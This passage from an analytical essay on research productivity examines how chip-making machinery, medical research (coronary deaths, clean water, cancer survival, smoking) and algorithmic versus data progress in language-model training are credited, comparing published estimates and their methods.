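If research makes up a constant share of the price, subtracting it leaves the growth rate of machinery unchanged and only lowers machinery's weight. For example, halving κ to one sixth would reduce the fall from 37-fold to 26-fold. As long as machinery grew faster than research, no correction of this kind can bring the fall below 18-fold.

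The objection goes further if research is also why firms buy the machines. EUV machines could expose only 9 wafers an hour in early 2014, but 140 by 2018, according to the optics.org chart *Productivity gains*. Few firms would have wanted the early version for mass production. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML says that a later model raised throughput from 160 to 220 wafers an hour and that the price rose to match. On this view, research also deserves credit for what the machines contribute, just as Jones credits technology with the capital that firms accumulate because of it. The 18-fold figure would then need no correction for machinery.

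It would be a mistake to measure machinery by what it can do. A new EUV machine processes 220 wafers an hour, as many as 24 machines from early 2014. If we counted it as 24 machines, we would count the research that made it faster twice, once as research and again as machinery.

Leaving machinery out is reasonable only if chip firms can buy whatever machines new research makes worthwhile, as in the invented field where equipment followed success. If they can't, extra researchers may develop processes that no factory can use.

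## Mortality: medical research and public health

Medical discoveries, like new chip processes, have no effect until someone uses them, and death rates also fall for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless compare the fall in mortality from a disease with the amount of research on it, which is much the same method they use for crops and chips.

### Years of life saved

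They measure output in years of life because American life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line since 1950, by 1.8 years per decade. To find how much one disease contributes, they start with a simple case. Suppose people face a constant yearly risk m₁ of dying from cancer and m₂ of dying from anything else. Life expectancy is then 1/(m₁ + m₂), and a small fall in m₁ raises it by

years of life saved = cancer's share of deaths × years lost per cancer death × percentage fall in the cancer death rate

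If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, each cancer death shortens a life by 20 years, and the cancer death rate falls by 2%, the gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. For all cancers, the actual gain per 1,000 people peaked at a little over 100 years around 1990 and declined to about 60 years in the 2000s.

Research spending is hard to break down by disease, so Bloom and colleagues count the publications on each disease in PubMed, the US database of medical literature, either all of them or only those that report clinical trials. A trial with fifty patients counts as much as one with twenty thousand.

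| Disease | Publications | Productivity per publication | Trials | Productivity per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | down 5.3-fold | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold | up 16-fold | down 23-fold |

For heart disease, the years of life saved hardly changed, so nearly all of the decline in research productivity comes from the growth of research. For all cancers together, the years of life saved almost tripled. The productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, from more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

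Guzey and colleagues object that counting years of life is inconsistent with the other cases, which define an idea as a percentage improvement. They calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold if each idea raises life expectancy by a fixed percentage, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. They prefer the logarithmic assumption because the risk of dying rises steeply with age.

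After presenting their results, Bloom and colleagues comment on the units and on the early rise in cancer productivity, but don't discuss causes of falling mortality other than research. They come closest in an earlier remark that a substantial part of the decline in heart disease mortality comes from people not contracting the disease. For this reason, they use the death rate of everyone aged 55 to 64 instead of the survival of patients, so their heart disease series includes the benefit of giving up smoking.

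### Dividing up the fall in coronary deaths

Epidemiologists have tried to separate these causes. In *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease, 1980–2000*, Ford, Ajani and colleagues (2007) used a model called IMPACT, which some of them had already applied in Europe, New Zealand and China. Coronary disease is a good choice for such a study because the fall in deaths from it made the largest positive contribution to the rise in American life expectancy between 1990 and 2015, according to Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020) in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*.

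Ford and colleagues first calculated the drop in deaths they had to explain. If people of each age had died of coronary disease at the 1980 rate, about 679,400 Americans aged 25 to 84 would have died of it in 2000. The actual number was 337,658, or 341,745 fewer.

For each treatment, they then calculated

deaths prevented = patients × share treated × relative reduction in deaths × one-year death rate

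In 2000, hospitals admitted about 102,280 men aged 55 to 64 with heart attacks and gave 84% of them aspirin, which reduces deaths by 15%. About 5.4% of such patients would otherwise die within a year, so aspirin prevented

102,280 × 0.84 × 0.15 × 0.054 = 696 deaths

They subtracted the benefit of treatments that were already common in 1980. They also assumed that, among patients living at home, only 70% of those with symptoms and 50% of those without took effective doses. When patients had several treatments, they multiplied the remaining risks, so two drugs that each cut deaths by 20% would together cut them by 36%.

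The third step covers risk factors. Among women aged 55 to 64, average systolic blood pressure fell by 3.09 points. Each 20-point fall halves the risk of coronary death, which gives a coefficient of 0.035 per point. There were 26,352 coronary deaths in this group in 1980, so the fall in blood pressure prevented

(1 − e^(−0.035 × 3.09)) × 26,352 = 2,701 deaths

For smoking, diabetes and inactivity, they estimated the fraction of deaths due to the risk factor in each year. If a proportion P of people have the risk factor and it multiplies their risk by RR, this fraction is P(RR − 1) / [1 + P(RR − 1)]. Among men aged 65 to 74, the prevalence of diabetes rose from 14.5% to 20.7%. With RR = 1.93, this raised the fraction from 0.119 to 0.161, which meant 5,168 more deaths.

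The results for the whole population are:

| Cause | Share of the fall in deaths |
| --- | --- |
| **All treatments** | **47%** |
| Drugs and rehabilitation after a heart attack or heart surgery | 11% |
| Initial treatment of heart attacks and unstable angina | 10% |
| Treatment of heart failure | 9% |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 7% |
| Statins for people without heart disease | 5% |
| Surgery and angioplasty for chronic angina | 5% |
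| **All risk factors** | **44%** |
| Lower cholesterol | 24% |
| Lower blood pressure | 20% |
| Less smoking | 12% |
| Less physical inactivity | 5% |
| Higher body-mass index | −8% |
| More diabetes | −10% |
| **Unexplained** | **about 10%** |

The Nebraska study of corn calculated breeding's share by subtraction, whereas Ford and colleagues estimated the contributions of both treatments and risk factors directly. Their estimates could have added up to far more or less than the true total, but the sum came within 10% of it. This is somewhat reassuring, although an overestimate of one could have cancelled an underestimate of the other.

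The uncertainty is large. When Ford and colleagues set every input to its lowest or highest plausible value, their estimate of 696 deaths prevented fell to 259 or rose to 1,501. The range for all treatments together was 58,065 to 347,395, and the upper figure is more than the entire fall in deaths. The range for risk factors was narrower, from 117,165 to 198,360. The inputs are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction, so the truth is probably well inside these limits. But Ford and colleagues took the effects of treatment from randomized trials, and they acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit in ordinary practice.

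### Treatments, risk factors and research

Blood pressure and cholesterol appear twice in the table because drugs lower them too. To avoid counting the same deaths twice, Ford and colleagues left people on blood-pressure drugs or statins out of the risk-factor estimates and counted the drugs' benefit as treatment. If we counted that benefit under risk factors instead, risk factors would account for about 56% of the fall and treatments for 35%.

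Treatment is not the same thing as research, either. In the formula for treatments, research mainly determines how much a treatment reduces deaths. If hospitals had given aspirin to 42% of those men instead of 84%, it would have prevented half as many deaths, with no change in what anyone knew. (Aspirin itself dates from the 1890s. Later trials contributed the evidence that it helps after a heart attack.)

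Even so, crediting research with treatments alone gives a useful check on the heart disease figures. The level of research productivity falls by half or more, but its trend changes only if the share due to treatments changed. An earlier American study that Ford and colleagues cite put that share at 40% for 1968–1976, compared with their own 47% for 1980–2000. If these shares are typical of the beginning and end of the period, then

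25.3 × 0.40 / 0.47 = 21.5

so productivity per trial fell about 22-fold instead of 25-fold. Productivity per publication fell 4.5-fold instead of 5.3-fold.

By 2011, treatments may have accounted for a much higher share of the fall in coronary deaths. *The impact of biomedical innovation on US mortality, 1999–2019* concludes that without such innovation, age-adjusted death rates from all causes would not have fallen at all. If treatments produced the whole fall in coronary deaths by 2011, productivity still fell 10-fold per trial, but only about twofold per publication. The share can exceed 100%, because obesity and diabetes were pushing deaths up. If treatments were preventing about twice as many deaths as the observed fall, which is possible, the decline per publication would disappear. They would have to prevent ten times as many for the decline per trial to disappear.

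Smoking and diet cannot affect the number of new drugs, which makes it a useful measure of research output. The number that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year has shown little trend since 1970, while pharmaceutical research rose ninefold. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then recovered somewhat, leaving an overall fivefold fall by 2014. But this measure counts a minor drug as much as a major one.

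### Clean water

Life expectancy rose fastest in the first half of the twentieth century, by about 3.8 years per decade. A comparison going back to 1900 would therefore make early medical researchers look extremely productive unless it accounted for other causes. Clean water may be one, because American cities were building filtration plants and chlorinating their water at the time.

In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), Cutler and Miller estimated that clean water was responsible for nearly half of the fall in total mortality in major cities, three quarters of the fall in infant mortality, and nearly two thirds of the fall in child mortality. They relied on the fact that cities adopted clean water technology at different times. If one city began filtering its water in 1905 and another in 1912, and deaths dropped between those years only in the first, filtration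 is a likely reason. The method works only if the first city did not make other improvements at the same time, such as inspecting its milk.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 major cities between 1900 and 1940 and added sewage treatment and bacteriological standards for milk to the measures examined. They found that water filtration reduced infant mortality by 11–12%. None of the other measures, including chlorination, appeared to contribute to the fall in mortality.

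An effect of 11–12% explains much less than three quarters of the decline. Suppose that infant mortality fell by two thirds over the period. An 11.5% reduction accounts for 17% of that fall if filtration came first, when there were more deaths to prevent, and for 6.5% if it came last. Calculating the share from logarithms of mortality gives 11%. Converting effects to shares is easy to get wrong, and Cutler and Miller, in *Erratum*, corrected a mistake in how they had calculated shares from regressions on the logarithm of mortality.

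Much of the disagreement about infant mortality came from copying errors. In *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) reported that Cutler and Miller had miscopied 79 of 410 infant death counts. Correcting the errors cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two thirds.

Cutler and Miller (2022), in a comment on *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, corrected copying errors that they called "unambiguous data mistakes" and accepted that the effects on infants were smaller. But they still attributed 38% of the fall in total mortality to filtration, down from 43% originally. The errors therefore cannot explain the dispute over total mortality, which must come from differences in the sample or statistical method.

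Anderson and colleagues suggest that better living conditions and nutrition caused the decline, but admit that this is an educated guess. On either account, much of the early gain seems not to have come from the medical research of the time. A comparison starting in 1900 would then exaggerate the decline in research productivity, for the same reason that nitrogen exaggerated it for corn.

### Cancer survival and earlier diagnosis

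For cancer, Bloom and colleagues use the share of patients aged 50 and over who are alive five years after diagnosis. This measure leaves out any benefit from preventing cancer, and it can rise without anyone living longer.

Earlier diagnosis can raise five-year survival rates without extending anyone's life, an effect epidemiologists call lead-time bias. For example, a man may have a tumour that will kill him at 70, whatever his doctors do. If they find it at 67, because he has symptoms, he dies within five years. If a screening test finds it at 63, he is alive at 68 and counts as a survivor, although he still dies at 70.

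Screening also finds slow tumours that would never have killed anyone. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients survive for five years, and a new test adds 1,000 people with harmless tumours, who all survive. Survival rises from 40% to 70%, but the number of deaths stays the same. Bloom and colleagues convert survival into a mortality rate by taking its negative logarithm, so the rate would fall from 0.92 to 0.36, and their formula would count that fall as years of life saved.

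Mammography and blood tests for prostate cancer became common in the United States during the 1980s and early 1990s. Earlier diagnosis may therefore partly explain why measured gains against cancer peaked around 1990, and the measured fall in productivity since the mid-1980s may be steeper than the true one. Some of the gain was surely real, because doctors can treat many cancers better when they find them early.

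Deaths from cancer per 100,000 people don't depend on the date of diagnosis, so they avoid both problems. They do depend on how many people get cancer, and therefore on smoking. In *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality*, Lichtenberg controls for changes in the number of people diagnosed and tests whether the types of cancer with more new medical ideas had larger gains in survival and larger falls in mortality. His estimates suggest that newer ideas led to a 38% decline in the rate of death from cancer before age 80. Earlier diagnosis is a less likely explanation for this decline than it would be for a rise in survival.

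### Smoking and the delay between discovery and benefit

Ford and colleagues attribute 12% of the fall in coronary deaths to the decline in smoking, from 36.3% of adults in 1980 to 24.6% in 2000. It is debatable whether medical research should get credit for this. *The impact of biomedical innovation on US mortality, 1999–2019* lists the decline in smoking among the factors other than biomedical innovation. But researchers had shown that smoking kills, which gave people a reason to quit and governments a health reason to tax cigarettes. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their first study linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950.

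An anti-smoking campaign is a complementary input, because a government could still save lives by raising the cigarette tax if all research stopped tomorrow. Like fertilizer, though, it also embodies earlier research. Part of its benefits should therefore count toward what medical research has been worth since 1950, but none should count toward the case for funding another heart trial, since the trial is unlikely to make many people quit smoking.

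There is no obvious way to say how large a part research played. If a smoker quit only because she knew the danger and a tax had raised the price, removing either the research or the tax would have left her smoking. A wider accounting also has to include relevant research on other diseases. Doll and Hill were studying lung cancer, so a count of publications on heart disease would omit their work even though it helped to prevent heart attacks.

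The delay between research and its effect on mortality causes a further difficulty. Thirty years after Doll and Hill's study, more than a third of American adults still smoked. When someone who quit in 1985 avoids a fatal heart attack in 1995, Bloom and colleagues' method compares the years of life saved with the trials published around 1995. Research on treatments also takes time to affect survival. Lichtenberg estimates that about 70% of the rise in five-year cancer survival between 1994 and 2008 may have been due to newer medical ideas from 12 to 24 years earlier. With that delay, the research relevant to survival in 1975 would have appeared between 1951 and 1963.

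A constant delay doesn't change the trend in productivity if research always grew at the same rate. Cancer trials grew by 8.5% a year between 1975 and 2006. If they had always grown at that rate and the delay was 18 years, the relevant number of trials for any year would be that year's number divided by 4.6. Productivity would be 4.6 times higher in every year but would fall just as fast.

If trials had instead grown by only 4% a year between 1957 and 1988, the relevant research would have risen 3.5-fold rather than 14-fold, and productivity per trial would have fallen by a factor of 1.2 rather than 4.8. But randomized trials were still new in the 1950s, so their number may have grown faster in the earlier period, in which case the true decline would be steeper than the measured one.

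## How the training efficiency of language models is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because developers get more out of each unit of it. Separating the two contributions is much like dividing the fall in coronary deaths among its causes, but it is easier in one respect, because computing power has an unusually regular effect on a language model.

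### Scaling laws

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by giving a probability to every possible token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities.

The standard measure of prediction error is the loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct token). If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/20, its loss is log 20, or about 3.0. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e^loss, or 20 in this example.

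A scaling law is an equation that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

where

- N is the number of parameters;
- D is the number of tokens in the training data;
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly;
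- a, b, p and q are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

If p = 0.3, increasing the number of parameters tenfold halves the error from limited size, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Extra parameters don't reduce the last term, so developers usually increase N and D together.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 · N · D operations. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP).

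### Adding a time term

A scaling law describes models that differ only in size and amount of data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, extended it to compare models from different years. They assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective at a constant rate:

effective N = N · e^(n·t)

effective D = D · e^(m·t)

Here t is the model's publication date, in years after some starting point. Effective N and effective D then replace N and D in the scaling law. With n = 0.35, for example, a model with one billion parameters published two years after the starting point would have an effective N of two billion.

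Training compute is proportional to N · D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + m when actual compute stays the same. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Equivalently, developers could reach the same loss with half the training compute after 8 months.

Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and could use 231 of them. Those 231 all had results on one of three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and an older one called the Penn Treebank. They used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The version they chose omits E, which they could not estimate well from their data.

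"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year.

Those figures come from the preprint. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues still give about 8 months, but with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. Anson Ho later surveyed such estimates for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. He attributes the wider interval to updated data and says that a bug that the researcher Parker Whitfill found in the code made little difference.

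The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. This range is about the same as the preprint's interval, but the published version's interval is far wider.

### The time term is a residual

This equation contains parameters, tokens and a date, but no term that describes the algorithm. If two models have the same N and D but one came out four years later and has a lower loss, the whole difference goes into the time term. That term is therefore a residual, like Solow's. The later model may have a better architecture, but its developers may also have used cleaner text or tested it under settings that favored it.

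Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of data, so their estimate covers both. They also think researchers may have moved towards more favourable ways of testing, but they doubt this could explain gains as large as those they found.

As in growth accounting, the residual shrinks when we account for another input. Ho and colleagues did this for the transformer, the dominant architecture for language models since its introduction in 2017, by adding a variable that marks which models use it. They estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the progress they measured since 2014. The interval for the factor runs from 3.3 to 45.7, so the true share could be quite different.

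A further difficulty is that training compute was growing at the same time, doubling about every six months. Suppose, in an invented example, that the part of the loss above E falls by 20% a year while training compute grows fourfold. How much progress came from everything except compute depends on how strongly the loss responds to compute:

| Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Yearly compute saving from everything else |
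| --- | --- |
| 21% | 2.3-fold |
| 17% | 4.1-fold |
| 11% | 22-fold |

If developers published only one model each year, each larger than the last, the data would fit all three rows equally well. The same problem arises in separating the effects of staff and equipment when both grow smoothly. An estimate is possible because developers publish models of different sizes in the same year.

But this solution assumes that everyone in a given year has equally good methods and data. If the companies with the largest budgets also have the best methods, their models do better for both reasons, so the estimated effect of compute is too large and the time term is too small. If researchers with small budgets tune their models more carefully, the error goes the other way. Anson Ho reports an argument by Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one, and calls this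 a potentially quite devastating objection to his own paper.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues extrapolate their estimates over 2014–2023 and calculate that better algorithms had the same effect as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. They are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because they never observe a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models.

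They divide the improvement in predictions itself among the factors using Shapley values, a game theory method for splitting a joint gain among the players who produced it. Each factor is credited with the average improvement it adds across every order in which the factors could be added.

A hypothetical program that recognizes objects in photographs makes errors on 40% of them. More compute alone would reduce the error rate to 30%, a better algorithm alone to 32%, and both together to 20%. Compute reduces the error rate by 10 percentage points if it is added first and by 12 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11. The algorithm reduces it by 8 or 10 points, so its Shapley value is 9. The two values add up to the full 20-point reduction.

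In the invented field where new seed added 10 or 40 bushels, depending on the order, the method assigns 25 bushels to seed and 35 to fertilizer. These numbers are no truer than the original ones. The method splits the joint effect equally, which is a reasonable convention if the shares must add up.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier fitted an equation with a time term to about a hundred image-recognition programs tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Epoch AI's summary, they attributed roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The estimated effect of better algorithms was equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

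For language models, Ho and colleagues found a smaller share for algorithms, between 5% and 40% of the fall in perplexity. It depends greatly on which two models they compare:

| Models compared | More parameters and tokens | Time term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network (2012) and LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) and GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

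(Recurrent networks read text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved version.) GPT-2 was much larger than the transformer it is compared with but came out only a year later, so the time term could grow only a little.

In all these calculations, the share credited to "algorithms" comes from the time term, so it includes any gains from better data that the term captures. Ho and colleagues also split the time term into more effective parameters and more effective data, and attributed most of it to data. Anson Ho now considers this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

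### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people want a language model to do something other than predict Wikipedia text. Developers now do a great deal of post-training, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem, and the 2024 study deliberately excludes it. Benchmarks, which are sets of scored questions or tasks, capture more of what post-training achieves. But models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, so a single benchmark rarely covers enough years to show a trend.

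Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, combines about 40 benchmarks to get round this. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, the overlaps make it possible to place about 200 models on one scale, including pairs that were never tested on the same benchmark.

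The next step relates capability to training compute C:

capability = k · log C + h

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and h stands for everything else about how the developers built the model. The researchers estimated k from three families of models by Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Within a family, the developers used the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. This is a real improvement on relying on whatever models happened to come out in the same year. On average k was 0.168, and h rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly reduction in compute was

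e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The range across the three families is 1-fold to 50-fold. The estimates are 5-fold for Llama, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because extra compute helped less in that family, so more of the progress is attributed to h, as in the invented example above. The three families contain only 12 models in total. A simpler regression on the same capability data gives 20-fold, according to Anson Ho's survey.

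The researchers excluded models they knew to be distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a larger model. However, h still includes the effects of better data and post-training, and the calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### The cost of catching up

The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls after that model is built.

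The method uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on this index, MIRI found the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these models gives the yearly rate of efficiency gain at that score. The median rate for 2023–2025 is 16-fold, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the analyst estimates a rate of 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

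Only the score stays fixed in this comparison. Later developers may use better data, more post-training or the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

Some of the lines are based on very few models. For an index score of 45, the rate is about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* acknowledges that nobody made that much progress in a week. For a score of 50, the rate is based on two models and is only 2-fold a year.

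Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers on the Rosetta Stone project, objected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. MIRI repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that claim, but he still sees such widely scattered results as a sign that the method is unreliable.

MIRI and Shah disagreed less about the near future. MIRI predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall 20-fold within a year, and Shah's forecast implied about 13-fold. But Shah expected this measure to overstate algorithmic progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks.

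### Why the rates differ

| Measure of performance | Years | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on fixed text | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Capability from many benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Compute needed to catch up | 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The first is a 90% confidence interval, the second is the spread of results across model families, and the third is a personal judgement. They overlap so much that we can't be sure the true rates differ. The estimates also cover different periods, and progress may have sped up. But there are also good reasons to expect the estimates to differ.

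Loss on fixed text measures only how well a model predicts that text. A company that pays mathematicians to write thousands of solved problems may greatly improve its model's score on a mathematics benchmark without the model predicting Wikipedia any better. If efficiency is measured by benchmark score, this improvement looks like a large reduction in the compute needed for training.

Reasoning at length before answering has a similar effect. It raises a model's score by using more compute on each question, but the figure for training compute doesn't include this extra compute.

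Later developers can catch up more easily because they can learn from the first model. Suppose a company spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a model. Two years later, another company uses that model's answers as training data and matches it with 10²³ FLOP. This counts as a 100-fold saving, or 10-fold a year. But the second company could not have trained its model this way without the first. The saving also does not show that anyone could now use 10²⁵ FLOP to build a better model than the first.

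The catch-up measure also depends on its starting model, which is the first to reach a given score. That model's developer may have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods. At each later step, the measure selects the model with the lowest estimated compute, so it also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated.

The catch-up rate, including all the borrowing, is the relevant measure of how quickly a new capability will spread to smaller developers, but it is a poor basis for estimating what researchers contributed to progress at the frontier.

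### What the estimates contain

Anson Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He also finds this rate suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and their designs do not look different enough to explain a millionfold gain. Depending on the method, the residual can include:

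- **The model recipe**, such as the change from recurrent networks to transformers.
- **Training data**, including better selection of text and examples written by experts or other models.
- **Allocation**, meaning how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens. The equation for loss contains N and D separately, so it can allow for this, but the benchmark methods use only total compute.
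- **Scale**, because some recipes save more compute in larger training runs, so that the measured rate depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).
- **Unrecorded compute**, such as the compute for post-training, for answering questions at length, or for training another model whose outputs become data.

One comparison gives an idea of how these might add up. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $43,000, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy has since matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author claims no expertise in training such models, suggests how this 600-fold saving could break down:

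6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software that uses the hardware better) × 8 (better data) = 600

The numbers are guesses. If they are about right, the model recipe accounts for only about a third of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, that remains after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

None of these methods counts researchers, their hours or their experiments, so a 3-fold yearly reduction in compute could be the work of a hundred people or ten thousand. For any given growth in research input, raising the estimate from 3-fold to 10-fold a year roughly doubles the estimated returns to research, because the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency rises from 110% to 230% a year. If half of that 230% came from something other than research, the estimated returns would be almost the same as under the 3-fold estimate.

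## Better training data counted as better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He would split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, rather than into compute and a remainder called algorithms.

Millidge's clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from a great deal of synthetic text (text generated by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge can name only a few algorithmic changes that had a large effect. One is reinforcement learning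 on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on having suitable problems.

Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, knows of no better case for this view and finds it strongest on synthetic data. But he isn't sure it fits the measurements, because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very fast progress. Others give algorithms more credit. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, attributes a roughly twofold gain to one new optimizer, Muon.

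Millidge suggested settling the question by training an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data, using the same compute each time.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

A 2026 paper reports a fuller version of this test. It uses one openly published model recipe and one public corpus (collection of training text) for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The first corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, which comes from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a trained classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model.

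They trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from its training corpus. All the models used the same tokenizer and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

The experimenters compared models using OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Comparing losses would have been unfair because the models were trained on different corpora, and some text is easier to predict than other text. To find a compute multiplier, they took the older version's score at a given budget and looked for the smallest budget at which the newer version matched it.

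| Improvement, 2019–2025 | Saving over six years | Saving per year | Range per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better corpus | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Better recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The ranges cover one standard deviation on either side. The 15-fold figure comes from compounding the joint yearly rate.

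On these figures, the data multiplier is more than three times the recipe multiplier. The joint rate is also well below the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss.

### Why the savings do not multiply

The experimenters describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. If the compute savings were independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7 = 44-fold, but the joint saving is only 1.57⁶ = 15-fold. They say they measured the joint rate directly and did not multiply the other two, but they don't work out what the gap implies. The calculations that follow are not theirs.

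Noise probably doesn't explain the gap. With both separate rates at the bottom of their ranges, the product is still 26-fold, while the joint rate at the top of its range gives 20-fold. (The experimenters warn that the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than the ranges suggest.)

So the credit depends on the order in which we add the changes, as it did for seed and fertilizer. The new recipe gives a 3.7-fold saving on the 2019 corpus but only a 1.25-fold saving (15 / 12.0) on the 2025 corpus. The new corpus gives a 12-fold saving with the old recipe and about a 4-fold saving with the new one. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint saving if we add it first and 52% if we add it last. The average of the two, which is the Shapley value, is 72%. Data gets more than half the credit in every case, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

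The claim of independence comes from a separate calculation. At a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the experimenters trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus. They fitted an equation in which each recipe and each corpus raises or lowers the score by a fixed number of points. This equation explained 88% of the variance in scores.

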